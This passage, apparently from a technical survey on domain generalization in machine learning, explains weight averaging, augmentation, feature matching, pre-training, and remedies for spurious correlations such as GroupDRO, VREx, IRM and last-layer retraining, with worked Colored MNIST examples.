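| Case | Squared bias | Variance | Covariance | Error of one model | Error of 20 averaged |
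|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly variance | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.086 |
| Mostly bias | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.172 |

In the top row, the calculation is $0.04 + 0.16/20 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 0.086$. The covariance is a quarter of the variance in both rows, so the models are equally correlated and the results differ only because the share of bias differs. Adding more models would help little, since even with infinitely many the errors would be 0.08 and 0.17.

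### How variance depends on the inputs

To connect variance with diversity shift, Ramé and colleagues assume that the network is so wide that it behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for its uncertainty at a new input. The formula uses a kernel $K(x, x')$, which measures how similar two inputs are to the network. They also assume that every training input has the same similarity $\lambda$ to itself and almost none to the other training inputs. The variance at a test input $x$ is then approximately

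$$\text{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{i} K(x, x_i)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the training inputs. If $K(x,x)$ and $\lambda$ are both 1 and the test picture has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two training pictures, the variance is $1 - 0.36 - 0.25 = 0.39$. A picture that resembles nothing in the training set has a variance of 1. Labels don't appear in the formula.

Averaged over a test set, the variance becomes

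$$\frac{n}{2\lambda}\,\text{MMD}^2(\text{training inputs}, \text{test inputs}) + \text{terms that depend only on the test set},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two samples, which is large if inputs are more similar to others in their own sample than to those in the other sample. For a given test set, then, variance grows as the training inputs move away from it. The formula can't tell us which of two test sets will have more variance, because the remaining terms change with the test set.

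The assumption about similarity is hard to accept for a trained network, for which two photographs of dogs should be similar. Ramé and colleagues cite evidence that examples do form blocks of similar examples by the end of training, but they only sketch a proof for that case.

They also treat the starting weights oddly, holding them fixed and attributing the variance to everything else that is random in training. In the logistic model of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the starting weights are the only source of disagreement, so runs that share them end up identical. Real networks fine-tuned from the same starting point do differ, because their loss has many minima and the order of the examples affects which one they reach. But the Gaussian-process formula wasn't derived from that process, so it is better read as an analogy for the spread between such runs.

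### Is diversity shift variance, and correlation shift bias?

The theory suggests a neat slogan: diversity shift is variance, and correlation shift is bias. The formula for bias in the same paper shows that this is too simple. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the correct labelling rules in the training and test environments, and let $\mathcal{X}_S$ and $\mathcal{X}_T$ be the inputs that can occur in each. If the average model $\bar{f}$ is almost exactly right on everything in $\mathcal{X}_S$, its squared bias on the test data is approximately

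$$\underbrace{\int_{\mathcal{X}_T \cap \mathcal{X}_S} (f_T - f_S)^2\, p_T(x)\,dx}_{\text{correlation shift}} + \underbrace{\int_{\mathcal{X}_T \setminus \mathcal{X}_S} (f_T - \bar{f})^2\, p_T(x)\,dx}_{\text{support mismatch}}.$$

Support mismatch belongs to diversity shift because it comes from inputs that could not have occurred in training, but it is part of the bias, so averaging runs cannot remove it. Suppose the correct output for a sketch of a dog is 1. If half of the runs give 0.9 and half give 0.1, the squared bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.16, so averaging helps. If every run gives 0.1, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is zero, so averaging does not help. The sketch is equally new to the models in both cases. Runs with the same architecture, pre-training and training photographs could easily make the same mistake on it.

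The other half of the slogan depends on how correlation shift is defined. Ramé and colleagues equate it with concept shift, which fits Colored MNIST because its labels are noisy. The correlation-shift term on that dataset, averaged over all combinations of shape and colour, is about 0.41, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give a total squared error of 0.25.

A cow on a beach is still a cow, so $f_T = f_S$ and the correlation-shift term is zero. If no cow in the training data stood on a beach, the classifier's error counts as support mismatch. If a few did, the picture lies inside the training support, and the formula predicts almost no bias. If the classifier still mislabels these rare cows, the assumption that $\bar{f}$ is accurate on all training inputs fails. The paper's more general formula accounts for this with an extra term for errors on inputs inside the training support, which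 grows when those inputs become more common at test time.

Variance isn't specific to diversity shift either. MMD increases when cows on beaches become more common, because the mix of inputs has changed.

The practical prediction is more reliable than the slogan. When a cue such as colour is highly predictive in training, every training run is likely to learn it, so the runs make the same mistakes and averaging does not remove them.

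### Averaging in practice

The method that Ramé and colleagues propose, diverse weight averaging (DiWA), tries to lower the covariance without letting the weights drift too far apart. It works as follows:

1. Start every run from the same pre-trained network.
2. Fine-tune it about 20 times with ERM, varying the order of the examples, the random augmentations and, within narrow ranges, settings such as the learning rate.
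3. Average the weights, either of all the runs or of those that improve accuracy on held-out training data.

Weight averaging was more accurate with the narrow ranges. When OfficeHome's art pictures were the test domain, averaging the weights of 20 networks trained with these ranges gave 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for ERM and 66.1% for an ensemble of the same 20 networks. With much wider ranges, the weight average fell to 56.6%, below ERM, while the ensemble still reached 64.3%.

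Ramé and colleagues tested DiWA on DomainBed, a benchmark suite that runs every method with the same code and network. They used five of its datasets, including VLCS, which combines photographs from four older collections. These are the accuracies on unseen domains for runs that trained the final layer before the rest of the network:

| Dataset | ERM | Ensemble of 20 | DiWA, 20 models | DiWA, 60 models |
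|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.9 | 88.1 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| OfficeHome | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.9 |
| DomainNet | 44.3 | 47.0 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
| Average | 65.6 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 68.0 |

The average gain of 2.4 points is large for this benchmark, but the gains on individual datasets don't track the size of the shift. DiWA gained 3.4 points on OfficeHome, where Ye and colleagues estimated a diversity shift of only 0.17, and 1.5 points on Terra Incognita, where they estimated 0.92. The gain on Terra Incognita is also smaller than ERM's margin of error there, 1.8 points. Those estimates are poor guides to the size of a shift, so the mismatch doesn't refute the theory, but the results don't confirm that part of it either.

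An earlier explanation for the success of weight averaging was that it finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Ramé and colleagues compared it with SAM, a training method that looks for flat minima directly. SAM found minima about as flat but scored 63.5% on the art pictures, and adding it to DiWA lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 66.7%. Predictions also differed less between snapshots from a SAM run than between snapshots from an ERM run. These results favour the explanation based on variance. They don't show that the variance came from diversity shift, because ensembles also help on test data that resemble the training data.

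Giving more weight to models that are more reliable on the training distribution can increase error under shift, because that reliability may not carry over. In an experiment on California house prices, *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?* (2026) found that weights based on each model's estimated variance on the training distribution raised the squared error under shift by about 50% compared with equal weights.

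On Colored MNIST, averaging failed as predicted. In the environment with the reversed correlation, ERM scored 10.3%, an ensemble of 20 models 9.9% and DiWA 10.6%. A rule based only on colour would score 10%, so the runs had evidently all learned the same rule. These figures alone are weak evidence against averaging, because IRM, a method designed for correlation shift, scored only 10.2%. All of these methods chose their settings on held-out training data, where using colour improves accuracy.

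The contrast appears when the test environment is used to choose the settings. IRM's published score is then 58.5%, while DiWA with all 20 models stays at 10.6%. ERM rises to 21.5%, but that score comes from whichever run did best on the test data, while the average includes every run, so the gap doesn't show that averaging made the models worse.

### Augmentation

Data augmentation changes the training inputs but keeps their labels, so the model trains on a wider range of conditions than the collected data covers. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, describe this as expanding the support of the training distribution. Simple augmentations flip, crop, blur or recolour an image. Others transfer the style of one image to another, or keep the part of an image's frequency spectrum that encodes structure and mix the part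 that encodes appearance. MixStyle works inside the network, where it blends the means and variances of the features of two images, often from different domains. This changes the images' style but mostly preserves their content.

All of this assumes that the altered images are closer to the test images than the originals are, and that the alterations don't affect the correct label. Neither is guaranteed. For example, blending photographs with paintings gives styles between the two, but a pencil sketch may still lie outside that range.

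Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, ask which features an augmentation should change. Some features that vary between domains are useful everywhere. A camera trap's background shows whether it stands in a savanna or a forest, which is evidence about the species. Other details, such as whether there are two trees or three, are irrelevant. Gao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of augmentation:

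- Generic augmentation, such as flipping the image, changes features that have nothing to do with the domain.
- Domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that varies between domains, including the habitat.
- Targeted augmentation randomises the irrelevant details and keeps the habitat.

They compare these in a linear model with unlimited examples from each of $D$ training domains. Each domain has a randomly drawn habitat and randomly drawn details, which together have $p$ dimensions. With few domains, some details will go with certain habitats by chance, and more pictures from the same cameras won't remove the coincidence. The model can then use the details to identify a camera and predict the animals that usually appear in its pictures, which doesn't work for a new camera.

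Let $C$ be the extra error, above that of the best possible model, from ignoring the habitat entirely. Domain-invariant augmentation always has an extra error of exactly $C$, however many domains there are. With no augmentation, and with generic augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

when $D$ is smaller than $p$. In their simulations, habitat had 5 dimensions and the details had 500. With 50 domains, the bound is $C(1 - 50/505)$, or about 90% of $C$. With targeted augmentation, the extra error shrinks roughly as $(\log D)/D$, at a rate that depends on the 5 dimensions of habitat and not on the other 500. The proof needs roughly a hundred domains in this example, but the simulations show a large advantage outside the range that the proof covers too.

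Gao and colleagues cut each animal out of real camera-trap pictures and pasted it onto a background from another camera that had also photographed its species. This raised the F1 score, averaged over species, from 30.2 to 36.5 on cameras not used in training. Using backgrounds from all cameras raised it only to 34.7, which supports the idea that habitat is worth keeping.

The same rule would not help a model recognize a cow on a beach. If no beach picture in the training set shows a cow, the rule gives every cow another pasture as its background, and cows and grass remain perfectly correlated. Pasting cows onto *all* backgrounds would break the correlation. The right augmentation therefore depends on whether the developer expects the link between background and animal to persist, which can't be determined from the training pictures.

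Similarly, in Colored MNIST, rotating the digits leaves colour as predictive as before, while recolouring them at random makes colour useless for predicting the label. Augmentation can remove a spurious correlation, but only if it changes the nuisance feature independently of the label, and someone has to know which feature that is.

### Feature matching

Feature matching trains a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in all the training domains. The usual form adds a penalty to the ERM loss:

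$$\text{average loss} + \alpha \sum_{e < e'} d\left(\phi(X_e),\, \phi(X_{e'})\right),$$

where $\phi(X_e)$ stands for the features of the inputs from domain $e$, $d$ is a distance between distributions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL compares the features' covariances and, in its common form, their means. MMD, used here as a training penalty, compares similarities within and between domains. DANN has no fixed distance. It trains a second classifier to guess the domain from the features, and trains the features to make that classifier fail.

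When the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons, the penalty discourages features such as brush strokes, which occur in only one of them. The hope is that the remaining features, such as outlines, also work for sketches. This assumes that the new domain shares what the training domains have in common, and that a classifier that works on the matched features in the training domains will also work in the new one. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, identify the second assumption behind alignment methods for object detection. They warn that strong alignment can erase information that the task needs. For example, if 10% of the patches from one hospital contain tumours and 50% of those from another do, any feature that reveals tumours must be distributed differently at the two hospitals, so the penalty discourages it.

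The penalty has little effect on a spurious correlation if the nuisance feature is equally common in every domain. In Colored MNIST, let $p$ be the probability that colour agrees with the label. If both labels are equally common, the share of red digits is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. A network that uses only colour already has identical feature distributions in all environments, so its penalty is zero. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) leaves feature matching out of its Colored MNIST experiment for this reason, as the input distributions there barely differ.

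The small difference between the training environments may lead a network to keep colour and drop shape. Shape and colour suggest the same label for 65% of digits in the first environment and 70% in the second, so if a network uses both features, their covariance differs between the environments. Dropping either feature would remove the penalty, but keeping colour gives a lower training loss because colour predicts the label better in training.

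Matching the features separately *within each class* changes this. Among digits with label 1, 80% are red in one training environment and 90% in the other, so colour now incurs a penalty. Shape doesn't, because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), this approach works on Colored MNIST only because the digit shapes and label frequencies happen to be the same in every environment. If one environment had more 7s and another more 9s, class-wise matching would penalise shape too. Many methods don't condition on the class. Zhang and colleagues point out that MMD-AAE, which combines MMD with an autoencoder, matches features across domains regardless of class and relies on a separate classifier to preserve the class information.

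### Pre-training

Pre-training means training a network on a large, varied dataset before fine-tuning it for the task. In the logistic model, it replaces the random starting weights $w_{\text{init}}$ with informative ones. Suppose the pre-training dataset contained sketches of many objects, and the model learned from them to ignore pencil strokes. The weight on strokes then starts near zero, and fine-tuning on photographs leaves it there, so the model gives the sketch of the horse a total of about −2 and labels it correctly.

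Within the space of the training inputs, the fine-tuning data determine the result, so the starting weights make no difference. If colour predicts the label in those data, the fitted model uses colour whatever its starting weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training can help a model extrapolate but doesn't correct biases in the fine-tuning data.

In the decomposition of Ramé and colleagues, pre-training affects two terms. It changes which inputs the network represents as similar, and therefore changes the variance. It can also give photographs and sketches overlapping features, which reduces the support mismatch that averaging does not remove. This assumes that the pre-training data contained something relevant to the new conditions.

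The theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues has limits. It requires the loss to have a minimum, but logistic loss has none if the model can separate the training labels perfectly, as large networks often can. Fine-tuning also usually stops early, so traces of the starting weights can remain even on familiar inputs.

A perfect spurious correlation is another exception, and it follows from the theorem. Suppose cow and grass are coded as 1, and dog and beach as −1. If every cow stands on grass and every dog on a beach, the training inputs are only $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which span a single line. A few wrong labels are enough to give the loss a minimum. The data determine only the sum of the animal and background weights, so the difference between the weights keeps its starting value. Pre-training that favours the animal's shape can therefore produce the right answer for a cow on a beach. Adding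 dogs on grass, $(-1, 1)$, makes the inputs span the whole plane. The data then determine both weights, and in this model pre-training no longer affects how a cow on a beach is classified.

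## Theory of correlation shift: misleading cues and the remedies for them

A classifier trained with ERM often relies on the background even when the training set includes a few cows on beaches. Remedies for correlation shift either give such exceptions more influence or penalise models whose errors or best final layers differ between environments. All these remedies need information that ERM does not use.

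### Why ordinary training uses a misleading cue

In Colored MNIST, ERM relies on colour because colour is the better predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the dataset to two bits, shape and colour, and calculates what ERM learns from unlimited data. With labels of 1 and −1 and squared-error loss, ERM predicts 0.89 when shape and colour both indicate 1, but −0.31 when shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, so the sign of its prediction follows colour. Collecting more images from the same two environments can't change this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

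A cow's shape, in contrast, determines its label, so a classifier could reach zero training error without the background. One common explanation for why classifiers use the background anyway is that it is easier to learn. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that ERM can use a misleading cue even when the cue is no easier to learn. They study linear classifiers on tasks where the core features are a perfect and simple guide to the label and the cue is imperfect. They find two causes, geometric skew and statistical skew.

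Geometric skew arises when the larger groups contain harder examples. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label. Suppose all cows are equally easy, with a shape value of 1, and the background is 1 for grass and −1 for beach. The weights for shape and background must then satisfy $w_s + w_b \geq 1$ for cows on grass and $w_s - w_b \geq 1$ for cows on beaches. Dogs, with the signs reversed, give the same conditions. The smallest solution is $w_s = 1$ and $w_b = 0$, so the classifier ignores the background, however rare cows on beaches are.

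Adding a half-hidden cow on grass, with a shape value of only 0.2, introduces the condition $0.2\,w_s + w_b \geq 1$. Using shape alone would require $w_s = 5$. The weights $w_s = 5/3$ and $w_b = 2/3$ also meet every condition and are much smaller, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. If the half-hidden cow appears on a beach, its score is $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, and the classifier labels it "dog".

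The larger group is more likely to contain such cases. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes by core features grow with the number of training examples, both for handwritten digits and for the small photographs of CIFAR10. They suspect that larger samples simply contain more rare, difficult examples. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed for the minority examples, whose cue disagrees with the label, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. If the cue takes the values 1 and −1, its weight in the max-margin classifier satisfies

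$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The weight is at least 0.8 if $r$ is 0.01, and at most 0.11 if $r$ is 0.9.

Statistical skew comes from the training process and appears even if all the examples are equally easy. Suppose that a share $p$ of the examples have the usual background and that gradient descent starts from zero weights. At first every example has the same loss, so with $p = 0.9$ the background weight grows at $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ times the rate of the shape weight. Later steps correct this very slowly. For the loss $e^{-\text{score}}$ and continuous training time $t$, the weights are given by

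$$w_s + w_b = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_s - w_b = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

With $p = 0.9$, the background weight levels off at about 1.1 while the shape weight keeps growing, to 6.4 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 13.3 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Halving the ratio of background weight to shape weight therefore requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similarly slow rate for a wider class of tasks.

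An experiment isolated statistical skew in neural networks by using two copies of each image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. The control set contained both copies equally often. The skewed set repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repetition adds no harder examples, so neither set had geometric skew, but networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the cue. In the CIFAR10 version, the skewed set had 455,000 images and the control set had 50,000, although both came from the same number of distinct photographs, 5,000.

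More data from the same source need not reduce either skew, because it adds usual and unusual backgrounds in the same proportion. Statistical skew depends on that proportion but not on the number of examples. For geometric skew, $r$ also depends only on the minority's share if the required weights grow as a power of the number of examples. With a 1% minority and square-root growth, $r$ is 0.1 for both ten thousand images and a million. If the source contains no cows on beaches, more data from it won't add any.

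### Giving the exceptions more weight

If the developer knows the label and colour of every training digit, the simplest remedy is group reweighting. Each example gets a weight of one divided by the size of its group, so all four groups count equally. Colour then agrees with the label half the time, and a rule based on colour has a weighted error of 50%, compared with 25% for one based on shape.

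GroupDRO, the method from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimises the loss on whichever group is worst:

$$\min_f \max_g R_g(f),$$

where $R_g(f)$ is the average loss on group $g$. The same formula works with environments in place of groups, but the result can be very different. Here are the two rules on Colored MNIST under each objective, using error rates as the loss:

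| Quantity | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the first training environment | 20% | 25% |
| Error in the second training environment | 10% | 25% |
| Average error (ERM) | 15% | 25% |
| Worst environment (GroupDRO over environments) | 20% | 25% |
| Worst group of label and colour (GroupDRO over groups) | 100% | 25% |
| Error in the test environment | 90% | 25% |

GroupDRO over environments still selects colour, because colour's worst training error is lower than shape's. Reweighting the two environments doesn't help, because colour agrees with the label for between 80% and 90% of the digits in any mixture of them. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a solution to the worst-environment problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors. GroupDRO selects shape when each group is a combination of label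 and colour, because the colour rule is wrong about every digit in the groups where colour and label disagree.

A large network can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss in any group, so the worst training loss no longer shows which groups the network will misclassify at test time. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* found that GroupDRO failed in this situation unless it was combined with early stopping or an unusually strong penalty on large weights. With that change, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

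The two skews suggest why. Giving an example more weight is like repeating it, which can remove statistical skew but doesn't change which examples are hard. If a picture shows a half-hidden cow on grass, the background is just as useful to a max-margin classifier whatever weight the picture has. Discarding pictures from the larger groups until all groups are the same size should reduce both skews, but it leaves less data for training.

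### Equalising the errors with VREx

Environment labels are often easier to get than group labels. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose VREx, which penalises differences between the environments' losses:

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R^e(f) + \beta\, \text{Var}\left(R^1(f), \ldots, R^m(f)\right).$$

To compare this with ERM, replace the sum by the mean. The colour rule has a mean error of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025, and the shape rule has a mean of 0.25 and no variance. Shape therefore has the lower total once

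$$0.15 + 0.0025\,\beta > 0.25,$$

which means a weight $\beta$ above 40. With the sum, as in the original formula, the threshold is 80. Networks train on a smooth loss instead of the error rate, so these thresholds only illustrate the mechanism.

It may seem odd to accept a higher training error just to make two numbers equal. To see why it works here, let $q$ be the share of digits whose colour disagrees with the label. The error of any rule based on shape and colour is

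$$(1-q)\,E_{\text{agree}} + q\,E_{\text{disagree}},$$

where the two $E$s are the rule's errors on digits whose colour agrees or disagrees with the label. This is a straight line in $q$. If the errors at $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.1$ are equal, the line is flat, so the error is the same at the test value of 0.9. GroupDRO over environments controls the error only between 0.1 and 0.2. In terms of distributions, the test environment equals eight times the first training environment minus seven times the second. Krueger and colleagues define a version of the method, minimax REx, that allows such negative weights explicitly.

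The argument assumes that the core features are equally informative in every environment. Suppose blurred scans made the shape rule wrong 35% of the time in one environment and 15% in the other. The variance of its error rate across the two environments would be 0.01, four times that of the colour rule, so the penalty would favour the colour rule. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a poorly fitted environment from a noisy one.

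Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that VREx lacked theoretical support and propose penalizing the square root of the variance instead. Adding this penalty to the mean error lowers the threshold on Colored MNIST from 40 to 2, because the standard deviation of the colour rule's error is 0.05. In their experiments, the method found an invariant predictor only under certain conditions.

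### How IRM compares environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, compares the best final layers instead of the errors. It divides the model into a feature extractor $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ and solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

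If $\Phi$ keeps only colour, a red digit has an 80% chance of label 1 in the first environment and a 90% chance in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If $\Phi$ keeps only shape, a digit has a 75% chance of having the label its shape indicates in both environments, so the constraint holds. An extractor that discards everything also meets the constraint, but its loss is higher.

Solving the inner problem at every training step would be expensive. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at $w = 1$ and penalises the slope of each environment's loss at that point:

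$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2 \right].$$

For a convex loss, a slope of zero means that multiplying all the predictions by the same number would not lower the loss. In this example, shape, colour and label are each coded as 1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. A model that predicts 0.7 times the colour has a slope of 0.07 in the first environment and −0.07 in the second, because its predictions are too large in magnitude for the first and too small for the second. A model that predicts 0.5 times the shape has a slope of zero in both.

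In the original experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test environment, not far below the 75% that a perfect shape rule would reach. Krueger and colleagues later made Colored MNIST harder by also varying the mix of labels, digits or shades of colour between the training environments. VREx did better than IRM in all three variants.

### What theorists have proved about IRM's limits

Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 can accept a predictor that full IRM would reject. In their example, shape does not match the label 10% of the time, and colour does not match it 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. They then reverse the link between colour and label, so that colour does not match the label 90% of the time. "Linear IRM" means IRMv1 with the slope forced to be exactly zero.

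| Method | Prediction if shape and colour suggest 1 | Prediction if only shape suggests 1 | Loss in the two training environments | Loss with colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three predictors choose the label by shape, but linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does and has the highest loss after the reversal. A predictor that treats the two labels symmetrically has only two free values here, and each environment adds one equation, which requires the slope to be zero. The shape-only predictor solves both equations, but so does the predictor in the bottom row, which has a lower training loss. Adding environments with other colour strengths doesn't help, because the slope is linear in $q$, and a linear function that is zero at two values of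 $q$ is zero at all of them.

The number of environments matters in other settings. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model with normally distributed core and nuisance features. When the input is a linear function of these features, full IRM recovers the ideal predictor only if there are more training environments than nuisance dimensions. Otherwise, except in special cases, some combination of nuisance features also satisfies IRM's constraint, and using it lowers the training loss.

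For example, suppose greenery and fencing have average values of 2 and 1 in cow pictures from one country and 1 and 2 in those from another. For other animals the averages have the opposite sign, and the spread is the same throughout. Each cue alone has a different relation to the label in the two countries, but their sum has an average of 3 for cows in both, so the constraint allows a classifier to use the sum. A third country with averages of 1 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because its average there would be 2. Photographs may have hundreds of nuisance dimensions, while PACS provides three training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a result that required many environments, but they called the requirement pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments.

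For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features near the training data and behaves like an ERM predictor everywhere else. With many nuisance dimensions, almost all the training data fall in the region where it uses only core features, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a distant environment where the nuisance correlations reverse, the predictor can be wrong almost every time. They extend all these results to VREx and similar methods.

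The non-linear theorem proves that a bad solution can score well on the objective, but not that training will find it. It also requires nuisance values in the test environment to be far from those in training. Kamath and colleagues point out that the training environments barely overlap with each other either, so the model can in effect memorise them. This setup is closer to diversity shift than to Colored MNIST, where the same two colours appear in both training and test. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against IRM under pure correlation shift, where the two-bit example is more damaging.

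IRM also helps little when the input determines the label, as it does for cows. The best classifier for the whole picture is then the same in every country, so an extractor that keeps everything, including the background, already meets the constraint. The IRMv1 penalty also disappears once the network fits the training data. If a loss is never negative and its curvature in $w$ is at most $L$, the square of its slope is at most $2L$ times the loss, so a small loss guarantees a small penalty whichever features the network uses. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) proves a theorem about predictors with low training loss and concludes that IRMv1 may accept an extractor of spurious features as invariant.

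Recent work leaves these limits in place, but some of it describes conditions under which IRM can work. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Toyota and Fukumizu that the IRM objective leads to robust solutions under suitable assumptions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) says that adding a penalty to make the network compress its features is a partial fix when core features determine the label. It also notes that IRM's performance depends on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation is. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), however, judges that IRM generalises poorly in theory and in practice.

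These positions are compatible, since IRM can succeed only if the cue is visibly unstable across the environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classification, therefore builds training environments with deliberately different cue strengths. Ordinary datasets may lack such environments or fail to record them. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that uses side information about each example to divide the data into environments during training.

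### Retraining the last layer

Much of the damage from a spurious cue may lie in how the network combines its features, not in the features themselves. Kirichenko and colleagues argue this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), where they find that ERM networks learn features of both the object and the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

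1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small sample in which all groups are equally common.

Suppose a network trained on Colored MNIST has one feature for shape and one for colour, each equal to 1 or −1. On the pooled training data, logistic regression gives shape a weight of $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$ and colour a weight of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, so colour determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. In a balanced sample, colour agrees with the label half of the time, so its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, while the weight for shape stays at 1.10. The new layer has few parameters compared with the whole network, so a small sample can be enough to fit it.

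Last-layer retraining fails if the network has discarded the core feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that this sometimes happens. They select features from all the layers before retraining the classifier and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. Like augmentation, last-layer retraining requires someone to identify the spurious features, because the balanced sample must be "unaffected by spurious features" (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

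### Mixing examples with LISA

LISA, which Yao and colleagues introduce in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022), changes the training examples instead of their weights. It builds on mixup, which blends two images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Plain mixup chooses the pair at random. LISA chooses between two rules:

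- Intra-label mixing blends examples with the same label from different domains. With colour as the domain, a red 7 and a green 8 give an image of intermediate colour that still has label 1. The same colours also appear among blends of digits with label 0, so colour becomes less informative.
- Intra-domain mixing blends examples from the same domain. A red digit with label 1 and a red digit with label 0 give a red image whose label lies halfway between. The label changes while the colour stays the same, so the network has to use shape to predict the change.

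At each training step, LISA randomly chooses intra-label or intra-domain mixing, with a probability the developer tunes. Yao and colleagues found that intra-label mixing helped more when there were many domains or the spurious correlation was fairly weak, while intra-domain mixing helped more when the correlation was strong. The first situation resembles diversity shift and the second resembles correlation shift, so the best probability depends on the dataset. Even intra-label mixing only blends domains already in the training set.

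### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs beyond ordinary labelled data | When it fails to remove the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | The group of every training example | A group has no examples, or the network fits everything regardless of weight |
| GroupDRO over groups | The group of every training example, and strong regularisation | A group has no examples |
| VREx | Environments in which the cue's strength differs | Reliance on the cue leaves the errors equal, or core features are harder to use in some environments |
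| IRM | Environments in which the cue's strength differs, often many of them | The input determines the label, or a combination of cues is stable |
| Last-layer retraining | A small sample with balanced groups | The network has discarded the core feature |
| LISA | The domain or nuisance value of every training example | The training set has too few unusual pairings to blend |

If cows always stand on grass and dogs always on beaches, the training set has no exceptions to reweight and no variation to compare. Last-layer retraining could still work if someone collected a few images of cows on beaches and dogs on grass, provided the network had learned the animals' shapes at all. It may not have, because the background alone is enough to classify every training image.

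### Why new conditions are outside their reach

GroupDRO gives a real guarantee if the test data are a new mixture of familiar groups. When group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the test data, the error is

$$\sum_g q_g R_g \leq \max_g R_g,$$

so it can't exceed the worst group's error, whatever the shares are. This assumes that the images within each group still look like those in training. If a share $\rho$ of the test images comes from an unfamiliar group, the bound weakens to $(1-\rho)\max_g R_g + \rho$. With the shape rule's error of 25% on red and green digits and a test set that is half blue, the bound is 62.5%, which is worse than guessing.

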